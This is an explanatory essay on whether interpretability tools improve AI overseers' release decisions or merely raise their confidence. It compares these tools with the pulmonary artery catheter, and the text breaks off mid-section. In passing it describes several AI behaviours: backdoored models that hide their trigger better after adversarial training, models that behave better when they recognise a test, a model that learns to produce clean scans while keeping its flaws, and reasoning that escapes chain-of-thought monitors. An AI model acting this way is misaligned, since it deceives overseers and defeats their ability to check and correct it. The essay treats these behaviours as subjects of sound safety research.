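# Can interpretability tools raise overseers' confidence without improving their safety decisions?

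## What interpretability tools measure and what an overseer decides

Interpretability research tries to explain what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does, often by reading the model's internal states as well as its outputs. Developers now use such readings in safety reviews. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used one interpretability tool while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Many studies assume that people judge a model better when they can see inside it, but *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls this assumption "largely untested". An overseer here is any person, team or AI agent that judges whether a model is safe enough to train further, release or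 keep in use. Researchers don't yet know whether interpretability tools improve overseers' decisions or mostly make overseers surer of decisions they would have reached anyway.

Suppose a reviewer must decide whether to release a new model. The model has passed its behavioural tests, in which testers give it prompts and grade its answers. An interpretability tool then reports "no sign of deception", and the reviewer, reassured, approves the release. That report could come from an incomplete search. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports finding no "deception circuit" (a set of connected components that together produce deceptive behaviour), when the circuit is in the other 70%. Even a complete search could miss something. The reviewer might also have approved the release without any reading from the tool.

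### What the tools read

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation. An activation carries information about the text so far and about what the model is likely to write next, but nobody can read it directly. Four kinds of tools turn activations into something an overseer can use.

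A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to detect one property, chosen in advance. The simplest version multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a score. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and coworkers on a model with a planted backdoor, where a trigger in the prompt switched it to harmful behaviour. The team took the average activation when the text answered yes to a question about doing something dangerous, subtracted the average when it answered no, and scored new activations by how far they pointed in the resulting direction. A triggered case outscored an untriggered one more than 99% of the time. MacDiarmid's team attributed this to how far apart the two groups of activations lay, so a subtler flaw might be harder to catch. A probe also shows only that an activation contains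 information, which the model may never use. The survey accordingly lists early detection and triage among the proper uses of probes, and evaluating a model's safety from probe results among the improper ones.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks an activation into a small number of active features from a dictionary that can contain millions. People or language models label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The user gets a list of concepts without having to name the property of interest beforehand. But the labels can mislead. A feature for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points also often share fewer than half their features. An inactive "deception" feature is therefore weak evidence that deception is absent.

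An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues developed the general-purpose version in *Activation Oracles* (2025). In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), for example, researchers asked an oracle whether a model believed it was under evaluation or in deployment. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual in it. They asked with the two options in both orders to cancel any preference for the one mentioned last. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong and answer even when unsure. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that information can also be present in an activation without appearing in the oracle's answer, so a negative answer may mean only that the oracle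 could not express what was there.

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in text without needing a question. Its developers train it so that a second model can rebuild the activation from the description. The user gets a few short paragraphs for each token, and these often contain invented details. For example, an NLA given a text on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found broad themes more reliable than specifics, and claims that recur over several tokens more reliable than claims that appear once.

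### What an overseer can do with a reading

An overseer can use a reading to decide whether to release the model, delay it, send it back for retraining, investigate further, or restrict its use. Restrictions can include limiting who has access or running a monitor that halts suspicious outputs and alerts a person.

How accurate a tool must be depends on which of these decisions it informs. Further investigation can tolerate many errors, because the investigator checks each lead before acting on it. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. The NLA also invented details,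 but these did little harm because the researchers could check their suspicion against the data. Releasing a model because a tool found no problems tolerates much less error, since a false all-clear gives nobody a reason to look again.

### The ladder from reading to benefit

A similar problem arose in medicine with scanners. Patrick Bossuyt, in a keynote printed in *The Proceedings of the 19th International Cancer Imaging Society Meeting*, traces it to the arrival of computed tomography (CT) in the 1970s, when radiologists feared that payers would not fund such expensive machines without evidence that they worked. Such evidence is hard to produce because a scan usually helps a patient only through what doctors do with it.

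*The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991) presents the standard framework for judging a diagnostic test, a hierarchy of six levels. Researchers have since adapted it to laboratory tests, genome sequencing and AI software that reads scans. The right-hand column of the table below applies each level to the oversight of AI models.

| Rung | Question in medicine | Question in model oversight |
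|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | Is the image clear and reliable? | Does the tool give a stable and faithful reading of the activation? |
| 2. Accuracy | Does the test separate patients who have the disease from those who do not? | Does the reading separate flawed models from sound ones? |
| 3. Effect on thinking | Does the result change the doctor's estimate of the diagnosis? | Does the reading change the overseer's estimate that the model is unsafe? |
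| 4. Effect on action | Does the treatment plan change? | Does the overseer choose differently among release, delay, retraining, investigation and restriction? |
| 5. Effect on outcome | Do patients do better? | Do fewer harmful models reach users, without more sound ones being held back? |
| 6. Benefit to society | Do the benefits justify the costs? | Is the gain worth the computing, staff time and delay, compared with other safety work? |

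Fryback and Thornbury hold that success at each level is necessary but not sufficient for success at the levels above it. Six radiology societies give an example in *Radiology in the era of value-based healthcare*. An excellent MRI scan of a healthy 42-year-old with two weeks of ordinary back pain does well on the lowest two levels, but it may bring less benefit than an average head CT scan of a painter who has fallen from a ladder. Research is still concentrated on the lowest levels. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* attributes this to the assumption, which it describes as often invalid, that an accurate test will lead to effective treatment.

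Model oversight has the same gaps, including the one between technical quality and accuracy. During NLA training, the share of variation in the activations that the second model could recover from the descriptions rose from roughly 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8, while the rate of false claims about the input stayed about flat. Other measures of accuracy improved, some only slightly. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86% on one set of classification questions.

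An accurate reading may also tell the overseer nothing new. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the original text would probably score highly on all the tests they used to track their NLAs' progress. Even new information may not change the decision. For example, a reviewer might release any model whose estimated risk of serious misbehaviour is below 5%. If her estimate falls from 4% to 2%, she has learned something, but she would have released the model anyway.

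An overseer can also act on an accurate reading without making the model safer. The probe detected the backdoored model's triggered behaviour almost perfectly, but standard safety training had failed to remove the backdoor, and training against adversarial prompts often made the model better at concealing it. An overseer who responded to the probe by ordering more of the same training would have ended up with a model no safer than before, though withholding the model would have worked. A tool's effect on outcomes therefore depends partly on the remedies available to the overseer, and improving the tool cannot add to them.

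An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one over every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Money and staff time spent on these descriptions also can't be spent on behavioural testing.

The *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* adapts the ladder by adding a final rung, "local efficacy", because software that performs well in one hospital may not do so in another. This rung would suit AI models too, because a probe validated on one model could fail on its successor.

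### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

A tool could do unnoticed harm at the third rung, its effect on the overseer's thinking. People often confuse three terms that are useful here. Accuracy is how often a judgement is right, confidence is how sure the judge is, and calibration is how well the two match. When well-calibrated judges say they are 80% sure, they are right 80% of the time.

An interpretability tool can report high confidence in answers that are usually wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on models trained to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. Each oracle saw only the model's activations and had to name the word from a set of twenty. Accuracy ranged from 17% to 65%, depending on the oracle and the method. Each oracle then stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The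 oracle built on Gemma-2-9B answered "100" almost every time but was right on only about 22% of samples. The one built on Qwen3.6-27B reported higher confidence, on average, when it was wrong than when it was right.

A better way to measure confidence is to ask the same question twenty times and count how often the most common answer comes back. In one pair of samples where the secret word was "blue", the oracle's stated confidence was 100% for both a right and a wrong answer, while the repeat count gave 75% for the right one and 10% for the wrong one. Scoring all twenty candidate words directly worked better still, raising accuracy to between 53% and 65%. With that method, the most confident half of the answers was right at least nine times in ten. But it needs a list of possible answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal doesn't have.

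Calibration alone does not make a tool useful. An oracle that is right 22% of the time and always reports 22% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Torrielli and colleagues therefore also measured how often a correct answer received a higher score than an incorrect one. Both properties matter to an auditor who flags or releases a model depending on whether a score passes a threshold. If the scores are badly calibrated, the threshold will be too high or too low. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly warn that, in their own results, an NLA measurement of 20% for a model's awareness of being tested does not mean that the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time. They recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

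An overseer's calibration can get worse even when the tool works as designed. Suppose an overseer is 80% sure of each verdict and right about 80 models in 100. A new tool raises the overseer's confidence to 95%, but the number of correct verdicts stays at 80, so the overseer is now overconfident by 15 points. If the overseer orders extra testing whenever confidence is below 90%, that testing now stops. The tool has made the decisions worse without giving a false reading, because the overseer took more reassurance from it than it could support.

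### Three positions

Nobody disputes that interpretability tools could raise overseers' confidence without improving their decisions. People disagree about how likely this is with present tools and what overseers should do in the meantime. Some argue that overseers should not base release decisions on internal readings until trials show that doing so improves outcomes. They point to the pulmonary artery catheter, a heart-monitoring device that doctors adopted for the insight it seemed to give, before trials found that patients did no better with it. Others argue for using the tools now because they already reveal problems that don't show in a model's outputs, and setting them aside would leave overseers with less evidence. A third view is that neither answer suits interpretability as a whole, and that overseers should judge each tool by whether its readings would improve a particular decision.

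## The case for caution, from the history of the pulmonary artery catheter

The case for caution holds even if the readings are correct, because an instrument can measure something real, change what experts do and make them more confident without changing outcomes. Doctors took more than thirty years to learn this about the pulmonary artery catheter.

Barez and colleagues raise a similar worry about interpretability. They think false confidence may be the most insidious risk that interpretability brings to AI safety, and they class it as a present risk.

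### How a reading could mislead an overseer

Barez and colleagues describe one safety team that misses a deception circuit because it searched only part of the model, and another that relies on sparse autoencoders. In the second example, a developer gives a model extra safety training, and the team then examines the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour. It finds that none of them contributes to deception and concludes that the model is safer. But features with harmless-sounding labels can also influence deceptive behaviour, and the team never examined those.

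Searching more of the model would help, but a tool can do well on its own tests and still misdescribe the parts it covers. An SAE might reconstruct a model's activations accurately but in a different way from how the model computes them. A circuit might explain a behaviour in every example researchers tried, while another pathway produces the same behaviour on other inputs. A feature might have a clear, plausible label but no effect on what the model computes next.

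Even careful explanations can be incomplete. In 2023, Chughtai and coworkers explained how neural networks had learned group operations, which are rules for combining two elements into a third, such as adding hours on a clock. Stander and coworkers argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, Wu and coworkers showed that both explanations were incomplete and offered a broader one. The models that overseers review do far more than the single, well-defined mathematical task these networks had learned.

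Barez and colleagues want overseers to keep using the tools, which they expect to remain indispensable in the near term. They ask teams to report how much of the model they examined, limit their claims to that part, and combine readings with behavioural and adversarial tests. Advocates of caution go further and want overseers to wait for trials. The survey's examples of misplaced reassurance are hypothetical, so they show how false confidence could arise but not how often it does. The catheter is a real case in which experts trusted a revealing instrument before anyone had tested its value.

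### What the catheter measures

A pulmonary artery catheter is a thin tube that a doctor inserts into a large vein, usually in the neck or chest, and guides through the right side of the heart into the artery that leads to the lungs. Doctors began using these tubes in the 1940s, at first to find out how badly a heart valve was diseased. They needed X-rays to steer the tube, so they rarely used it outside specialised laboratories. In 1970, H. J. Swan, William Ganz and their coworkers published a paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* describing a catheter with a small balloon at its tip. Flowing blood carries the balloon into the artery, so doctors could insert the catheter at the bedside and leave it in place for days.

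The catheter gives two main readings. One is the wedge pressure. When the balloon blocks a small branch of the artery, the pressure at the tip reflects the pressure of the blood filling the left side of the heart, which the catheter never enters. The other is cardiac output, the amount of blood the heart pumps each minute. To measure it, a doctor injects a known amount of cold liquid upstream, and a sensor near the tip records how far the passing blood cools and for how long. Lee, Cohn and Ranasinghe (2011), in *Cardiac Output Assessed by Invasive and Minimally Invasive Techniques*, give the formula, which in simplified form is:

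cardiac output = (volume injected × temperature difference × constants) ÷ area under the cooling curve

Fast-flowing blood carries the cold away quickly, which makes the area small and the estimate large. If the area halves, the estimate doubles.

Doctors cannot get these numbers by examining a patient. Many believed the numbers would help them understand the patient's circulation, and that better understanding would improve treatment and save lives. Marik (2013), in *Obituary*, a critical history of the device, points out that this belief relied on the assumptions that the readings were accurate, that doctors could interpret them, and that the information was useful for treating critically ill patients.

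Interpretability appeals to overseers for much the same reason. It reveals something that a model's outputs do not, and it seems obvious that knowing more about a model should lead to better decisions. The same three assumptions apply, with overseers in place of doctors.

### Adoption without trials

Use of the catheter spread quickly after 1970. According to Marik, doctors used it in 20% to 40% of seriously ill hospital patients in the 1980s. Harvey, Stevens and colleagues (2006), in *An evaluation of the clinical and cost-effectiveness of pulmonary artery catheters*, write that it became a standard of care without any evaluation of its effectiveness or cost. Lee and colleagues note that a few studies in the early 1980s suggested better outcomes. But in 1987 Gore and coworkers reviewed hospital records and found more deaths among heart attack patients who had a catheter. They had not adjusted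 for how ill the patients were, so the finding was weak evidence of harm.

The physician Eugene Robin was the first to challenge the catheter's widespread use, in a 1985 editorial about "the cult of the Swan-Ganz catheter". In a second editorial in 1987, he called for doctors to stop using it until randomised trials had shown that it was safe and improved outcomes.

By then, many doctors were so sure of the catheter that they thought it would be wrong to withhold it for a trial, which made it harder to find out whether they were right. When Guyatt and an Ontario research group attempted a trial, they randomised only 33 of 148 potentially eligible patients. *A Randomized Control Trial of Right-Heart Catheterization in Critically Ill Patients*, their 1991 report, attributes 52 of the exclusions to doctors who considered the catheter ethically necessary. Doctors then inserted a catheter in eight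 of the 17 patients assigned to go without one. Ten of the 16 patients in the catheter group died, as did nine of the 17 others, but the trial was far too small to show whether the catheter made a difference.

Five years later, Connors and coworkers reopened the debate with *The effectiveness of right heart catheterization in the initial care*, a study of 5,735 critically ill adults at five US teaching hospitals. Doctors had chosen who got a catheter, so the researchers used each patient's records to estimate how likely that patient was to receive one, and compared patients whose chances were similar. The odds of dying within 30 days were 24% higher for those who received a catheter in their first day of intensive care (95% confidence interval 3% to 49%). This method cannot correct for anything the records leave out. If doctors tended to choose the catheter for patients who looked worse in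 ways nobody wrote down, those patients might have died more often even without it.

The Society of Critical Care Medicine, a US professional body, disputed the conclusions for this reason. It then held a conference of experts, who agreed that the published evidence in favour of the catheter was very poor, but they supported its continued use. Harvey and colleagues criticise the society for relying on expert opinion without a formal method for reaching agreement. Reade and Angus (2006) observe in *PAC-Man* that the disputed study nevertheless created enough doubt for large trials to become possible.

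### What the trials found

Researchers published five large randomised trials between 2003 and 2006. In the first, Sandham and coworkers enrolled 1,994 high-risk patients aged 60 or over who were due to have major surgery. Doctors treated one group according to targets for their catheter readings and gave the other standard care without the catheter. The catheter group received more heart drugs and transfusions, and more of them had blood clots in the lungs. Death rates were about the same in both groups, in hospital and over the following year. Reade and Angus note that most patients in the catheter group did not reach the targets before or during surgery, so the trial doesn't show what would have happened if they had. A French trial in 36 hospitals also found no effect on deaths, though it recruited more slowly than planned.

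The UK trial, known as PAC-Man, is especially informative because its investigators recorded what doctors did after inserting the catheter. Doctors in 65 intensive care units identified patients who they thought needed one. The investigators randomly assigned 519 to have a catheter and 522 to go without, and left all other treatment to the doctors. Doctors tried to insert the catheter in 486 patients and reported changing treatment within two hours for 389 (80%) of them. They changed the dose of a heart or blood pressure drug by more than a quarter in 43%, gave a substantial amount of extra fluid in 42%, and started a new drug in 32%. Yet 68.4% of the patients assigned to have a catheter died in hospital, compared with 65.7% of those assigned to go without.

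The difference in deaths could easily be due to chance. After Harvey and colleagues adjusted for age, severity of illness and other factors, the estimated risk of death was 9% higher with a catheter, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% lower to 27% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible. The trial's first report, *Assessment of the clinical effectiveness of pulmonary artery catheters* (2005), found no clear evidence of benefit or harm.

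Harvey and colleagues give the 80% figure only for patients with a catheter. Doctors in intensive care adjust drugs and fluids all the time, so they would probably have made some of the same changes without one. Many patients in the group without a catheter had a different monitor of cardiac output. In the units that offered no such alternative, 71% of patients with a catheter died, compared with 66% of patients without one, but those units contributed only 212 patients. PAC-Man therefore tested whether the catheter improved on what doctors would otherwise have used. An overseer deciding whether to adopt an interpretability tool faces a similar question, because she already has transcripts and test results.

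Harvey and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the lack of benefit, including chance. Doctors might have misread the data, read it correctly but chosen treatments that did not work, or failed to act on it. Perhaps no amount of information about the circulation could change the course of such severe illness. Doctors often changed treatment, so inaction seems unlikely to be the main reason. An overseer could also misread a tool's output, or respond to a correct warning with a remedy that fails, as with the backdoored model.

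The ESCAPE trial (2005) tested the catheter in 433 patients with severe heart failure at experienced centres in the US and Canada. Lee and colleagues mention a trend towards better physical functioning in the catheter group, but the catheter had no effect on the main measure the investigators had chosen, which was the number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital.

In PAC-Man, doctors could respond to the readings however they liked, so poor decisions might have hidden a benefit of the catheter. The Fluid and Catheter Treatment Trial (FACTT), published in 2006, addressed this by giving doctors explicit rules. *Pulmonary artery versus central venous catheter to guide treatment*, by Wheeler, Bernard and colleagues, reports that investigators assigned 1,000 patients with acute lung injury to either a pulmonary artery catheter or a central venous catheter, a simpler tube that stops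 at the entrance to the heart. *The Effect of Pulmonary Artery Catheter Use on Costs and Long-Term Outcomes* explains that they also randomly assigned each patient to receive generous or restricted fluids. The two catheter groups did not differ significantly in deaths within 60 days or time on a ventilator. Patients with the pulmonary artery catheter had about twice as many catheter-related complications, mostly irregular heartbeats.

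Many favourable reports about interpretability resemble the 80% figure from PAC-Man in that someone uses a tool, notices something and acts on it. The researchers who investigated Opus 4.6's replies in the wrong language could check their lead against the training data. But a doctor who gives more fluid and sees the patient recover cannot tell whether the patient would have recovered anyway. An overseer who approves a model after a reassuring reading is in much the same position.

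### Doctors' skill and doctors' confidence

Many doctors struggled to interpret the readings. In 1990, Iberti and coworkers gave a 31-question exam about the catheter to 496 North American doctors who worked in intensive care. Only 67% of the answers were correct. Marik reports similar results from *Intensive care physicians' insufficient knowledge of right-heart catheterization at the bedside* (1997), which covered 535 doctors in 86 French, Swiss and Belgian units. In a 1996 survey of more than 1,000 critical care doctors, 83% of answers were correct, but a third of the doctors could not identify the wedge pressure on a clear trace. Qualified specialists who were given identical readings chose widely different treatments.

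According to Marik, doctors agreed that their colleagues understood the catheter poorly, but each believed that he or she understood it well and used it to good effect, which could not have been true of them all. Marik's account fits the earlier example of the overseer whose confidence rises while the number of correct verdicts stays the same, but it is indirect evidence. PAC-Man's investigators measured deaths, length of stay and days of organ support, so their results cannot show whether having a catheter made doctors more confident. Reade and Angus suggest that the catheter may benefit the doctor and not the patient, because a number can make a patient easier to manage. They compare it to a thermometer, which gives a number for something a doctor can judge fairly easily by examination.

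The readings were also less precise than many doctors assumed. Marik concludes from several studies that cardiac output may have to change by at least 25% before the catheter detects it, but doctors judge whether a patient needs more fluid by looking for a rise of only 10% to 15% in the blood pumped with each heartbeat. A doctor who followed the readings closely could therefore have been responding to measurement error. Lee and colleagues, who are less critical, cite a 1982 estimate that differences of 12% to 15% are meaningful, and still treat the catheter as the standard against which researchers should judge newer devices.

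If Marik is right, the catheter fell short on several rungs of the ladder at once, so it isn't an example of an accurate instrument that failed to help. A better instrument with better-trained users might have done more good. Cautious overseers can reply that they don't yet know how interpretability tools perform on those rungs either.

Marik also suspects that the readings led doctors to overtreat patients. One study compared urgent repairs of aortic aneurysms, dangerous bulges in the body's main artery, at two hospitals. One hospital used the catheter in 96% of these patients and the other in 18%. The hospital that used it more often gave more fluid and heart drugs, and its patients had more kidney failure and longer stays. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. Overseers could make a similar mistake by retraining or holding back a sound model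 in response to an alarming result from an interpretability tool.

### Decline, and survival in heart surgery

Use of the catheter fell steeply, although estimates of when it peaked vary. Marik reports that US doctors used it most between 1993 and 1996, in 5.6 of every 1,000 hospital admissions, and that by 2004 the rate had fallen to 1.99. Perry, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Pulmonary artery catheters or central venous catheters for cardiac surgery*, count devices and put the peak in 2001, when US doctors inserted 1.2 million at a cost of about $2 billion. Over the next 15 years, use fell by roughly 90% in several areas of care.

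The trials only partly explain the decline in the catheter's use. Leurent and colleagues surveyed 32 French intensive care units in January 2020, and half said they never used the catheter in daily practice. The most common reason was a preference for echocardiography (ultrasound of the heart), and only 17% cited the lack of evidence for a benefit. Harvey and colleagues likewise attribute the decline in the UK mainly to less invasive monitors. Yet Reade and Angus pointed out in 2006 that large trials had tested those alternatives even less than the catheter. Many doctors had stopped trusting the device but still assumed that monitoring the circulation closely must help. If an interpretability tool performed badly in a trial, overseers could similarly switch to a newer tool that nobody had tested.

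Heart surgery is the main exception to the decline. Fukano, Iizuka and colleagues (2023) found in *Characteristics of pulmonary artery catheter use in multicenter ICUs in Japan* that doctors used the catheter in 64% of patients recovering from open-heart surgery. Across all intensive care patients, use ranged from 0% to 60% depending on the hospital. Such large differences are hard to explain by patients' needs alone, and Perry and colleagues cite international surveys that attribute them mostly to region and institution. Guidelines recommend against routine use in low-risk heart surgery, but no trial has been large enough to settle whether the catheter helps.

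Perry and colleagues therefore ran a pilot trial, called PUMA, to see whether a large trial would be feasible. It took place at three Australian hospitals that had been using the catheter in more than 80% of heart operations. Between July 2024 and February 2025, they randomly assigned 149 low-risk patients to a pulmonary artery catheter or a central venous catheter, and 147 received the assigned device. Kidney injury occurred in 34% of patients in the pulmonary artery catheter group and 19% in the other group. They treat this difference as a hypothesis to test, because the trial was small, they looked at many outcomes, and a different result in a single patient could have made the difference statistically insignificant. Other outcomes were similar between the groups, and no patient was known to have died within 90 days.

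### What the catheter's defenders say

Defenders of the catheter argue that a monitor is not a treatment. Lee and colleagues regard it as a diagnostic tool, which can help only if doctors have an effective treatment to go with it. This is a fair description, and some evidence supports it. Marik counts more than 30 trials in which doctors managed patients' circulation towards set targets around the time of surgery. Combined analyses of those trials show fewer complications and deaths, and the earliest trials used the catheter. But Harvey and colleagues note that the catheter was only one part of these programmes, so its own contribution is unclear. The argument also supports caution about interpretability, because it means that an accurate reading does not prove that a tool is beneficial.

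Others blame the way doctors used the device. *The Impact of a Pulmonary-Artery-Catheter-Based Protocol on Fluid and Catecholamine Administration* argues that doctors have to measure, interpret and respond correctly, and that failure at any step could hide a real benefit. The surveys of doctors' knowledge make this plausible. But patients in PAC-Man did no better in units with more experience of the catheter, and FACTT found no benefit even with explicit rules for treatment. Defenders can still object that the rules were wrong. Before FACTT reported, Reade and Angus predicted that a negative result might only prolong the argument about correct use. Defenders can blame incorrect use after any disappointing trial, whether of a catheter or an interpretability tool, so the objection carries little weight unless they say in advance what correct use would look like.

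A more specific criticism is that the trials enrolled the wrong patients. Critics of ESCAPE said it left out the patients with the most severe heart failure, who might have gained the most. Fukano and colleagues add that the trials of the 2000s did not test the catheter in patients who had just had open-heart surgery or were in cardiogenic shock, in which the heart suddenly cannot pump enough blood. Both groups are now among the patients most likely to receive the catheter. An average result can hide a benefit for a minority of patients, and Leurent and colleagues still see a small role for the catheter in the most complex cases.

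Observational studies offer some support for this view. Fukano and colleagues cite a review of such studies in which patients in cardiogenic shock were less likely to die if they had a catheter. *Year in Review 2025* (Yao, Asseff and colleagues, 2026) summarises Ju and coworkers' analysis of the records of 61,405 Korean heart surgery patients. Those with a catheter had 19% lower odds of dying within a year, though the benefit appeared only in hospitals that performed few operations. But when Fukano and colleagues compared similar patients in their own Japanese data, they found almost no difference. Among heart patients in shock, 4.8% of those with a catheter and 4.9% of those without one died in hospital.

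In all these studies, doctors chose who received the catheter. Critics dismissed Connors's finding of harm for this reason, but the objection applies equally to findings of benefit. Only randomised trials in these patients are likely to settle whether the catheter helps or harms them.

Some defenders value the additional information for its own sake, or think it could help in ways that death rates don't measure, such as letting doctors move patients out of intensive care sooner. In PAC-Man, survivors with a catheter did not leave intensive care sooner. They spent a median of 12.1 days there, compared with 11.0 days for survivors without one, a difference that could be due to chance.

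### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Interpretability has some advantages over the catheter. Inserting a catheter can injure the patient, and in PAC-Man it caused complications in 46 of 486 cases. Reading a model's activations does not harm the model, so the main drawbacks are the expense, the time it takes and any misplaced reassurance. Doctors may have no treatment that works, whereas an overseer who receives a credible warning can always withhold the model. Researchers can also plant a known flaw in a model to test whether a tool finds it, which doctors cannot do with patients.

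Other differences make misplaced confidence harder to detect in AI. PAC-Man's investigators could count deaths among 1,014 patients, nearly all within a few months. Developers release far fewer models, and a hidden flaw might not cause harm until long after release. If a reading reassures overseers without improving their decisions, they could rely on it for years before anything goes wrong. Researchers took decades to establish that the catheter was ineffective, even though intensive care produces clear outcomes every day.

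The longer people rely on a tool, the harder it may become to test. In Guyatt's 1991 trial, doctors kept out 52 of 148 patients because they believed the catheter was ethically necessary. In the later PUMA trial, doctors refused to enrol only three of 206 eligible patients, even at hospitals that used the catheter routinely. By then, five large trials in other kinds of patients had failed to show a benefit, which may have made doctors less sure that their patients needed it. Interpretability has no comparable trials to raise such doubts. If developers make the tools a standard part of release reviews before running such trials, reviewers may come to think it irresponsible to judge a model without them, even for the length of a trial.

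## The case for using the tools now

If overseers wait for trial results before using interpretability tools, they will have to keep judging models by their outputs. People who want to use the tools now think this is the greater danger, because a model's outputs may leave out what an overseer needs to know. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025).

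Developers train an AI model rather than writing it line by line like ordinary software, so they have to find out afterwards what it has learned. Amodei worries that training could unintentionally produce a model that deceives people or seeks power. Testers can look for such tendencies by interacting with the model, as Anthropic does, but a deceptive model's answers are poor evidence of its honesty. Amodei compares the method to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, where the answer might be informative but nobody would rely on it.

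Amodei also thinks examining models' internals could settle a dispute that studying their outputs has not. When he wrote the essay, experiments had shown that models could deceive after somewhat artificial training, but he knew of no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world conditions. Some people found the theoretical arguments for the danger compelling, and others found them laughable. If the danger is real, he expects "smoking gun" evidence of it to come from interpretability.

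Josh Batson, who worked on NLAs at Anthropic, gave another reason in an interview with Lawfare. Developers can try a model in many situations and make their best guess about how it will behave in the rest. If they understood how the model worked, they could reason about what it would do in a new situation. This matters for release decisions because users will put a model in situations that no tester has tried.

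### The comparison with medical scanning

Amodei's long-term goal is a "brain scan" for models that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it to treat the problems they found, and scan it again to see whether the training was working, much as doctors use MRI before and after prescribing a drug.

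But a model rewarded for clean scans might learn to produce them while keeping its flaws. Amodei therefore compares interpretability to a test set, the examples that researchers keep out of training to measure performance fairly. He advises developers to be very hesitant to train on scan results directly. He also warns against consulting them too often to guide changes during one training run, since each use leaks a little information into the training. Repeated scanning and retraining therefore makes the scans less trustworthy.

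The tool Amodei describes did not exist when he wrote. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in its Claude 3 Sonnet model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Anthropic wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and Amodei was willing to bet on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He opposed requiring such scans by law at that stage because it wasn't clear what the law should specify. His argument therefore supports developing the tools and trying them in safety reviews more strongly than it supports approving a model because a scan found no problems.

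### The decline of visible reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer who reads it may catch a plan to misbehave before the model acts on it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a unique opportunity for AI safety but warned that it might be fragile. If visible reasoning were always complete and honest, overseers would have much less need to look inside a model.

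In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, concluded that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some are weakening faster than the researchers had anticipated.

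OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests why the trend may continue. Models that are better at predicting text can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and some kinds of training can give models more control over what they write in their reasoning. The researchers consider both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models grow more capable.

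The decline of visible reasoning weakens the comparison with the pulmonary artery catheter. In the PAC-Man trial, doctors without the catheter could still examine their patients as well as before. Overseers without interpretability tools may learn less from transcripts with each new model, so a tool that adds little today could add more later. However, the decline of visible reasoning does not make internal readings more accurate.

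Internal readings could also become harder to use. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), which drew on interviews with 25 experts, warns that future models may not represent information internally in ways that people can interpret. It lists internal activations and visible reasoning as separate sources of evidence, so one might remain usable if the other is lost. But it concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode and that emerging methods are not yet mature enough to compensate.

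### How developers train an NLA

Much of the recent evidence for using the tools now comes from NLAs. Developers build an NLA from three copies of the same language model. They leave the first copy, the target, unchanged and collect activations, which are lists of numbers, from it. The second copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The third copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. If the description contains most of the information in the activation, the reconstruction should be close to the original.

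At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues solve this with preparatory training. They cut passages of text off at random points and record the target's activation at the last token. They then give the same text to Claude Opus 4.5 and ask what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbaliser learns to produce these answers from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the answers. Opus 4.5 is not given the activations, so its answers are guesses, and the researchers acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

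In the main stage of training, the verbaliser writes new descriptions and the reconstructor rebuilds an activation from each one. The reconstruction loss measures how far the result is from the original:

reconstruction loss = average of (original activation − rebuilt activation)²

Here the square means the sum of the squared differences across all positions in the list. Training rewards the verbaliser more for descriptions that lead to a smaller loss, and adjusts the reconstructor's predictions to reduce the loss further. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from how it wrote after the preparatory stage. Without that stage, some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

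Researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

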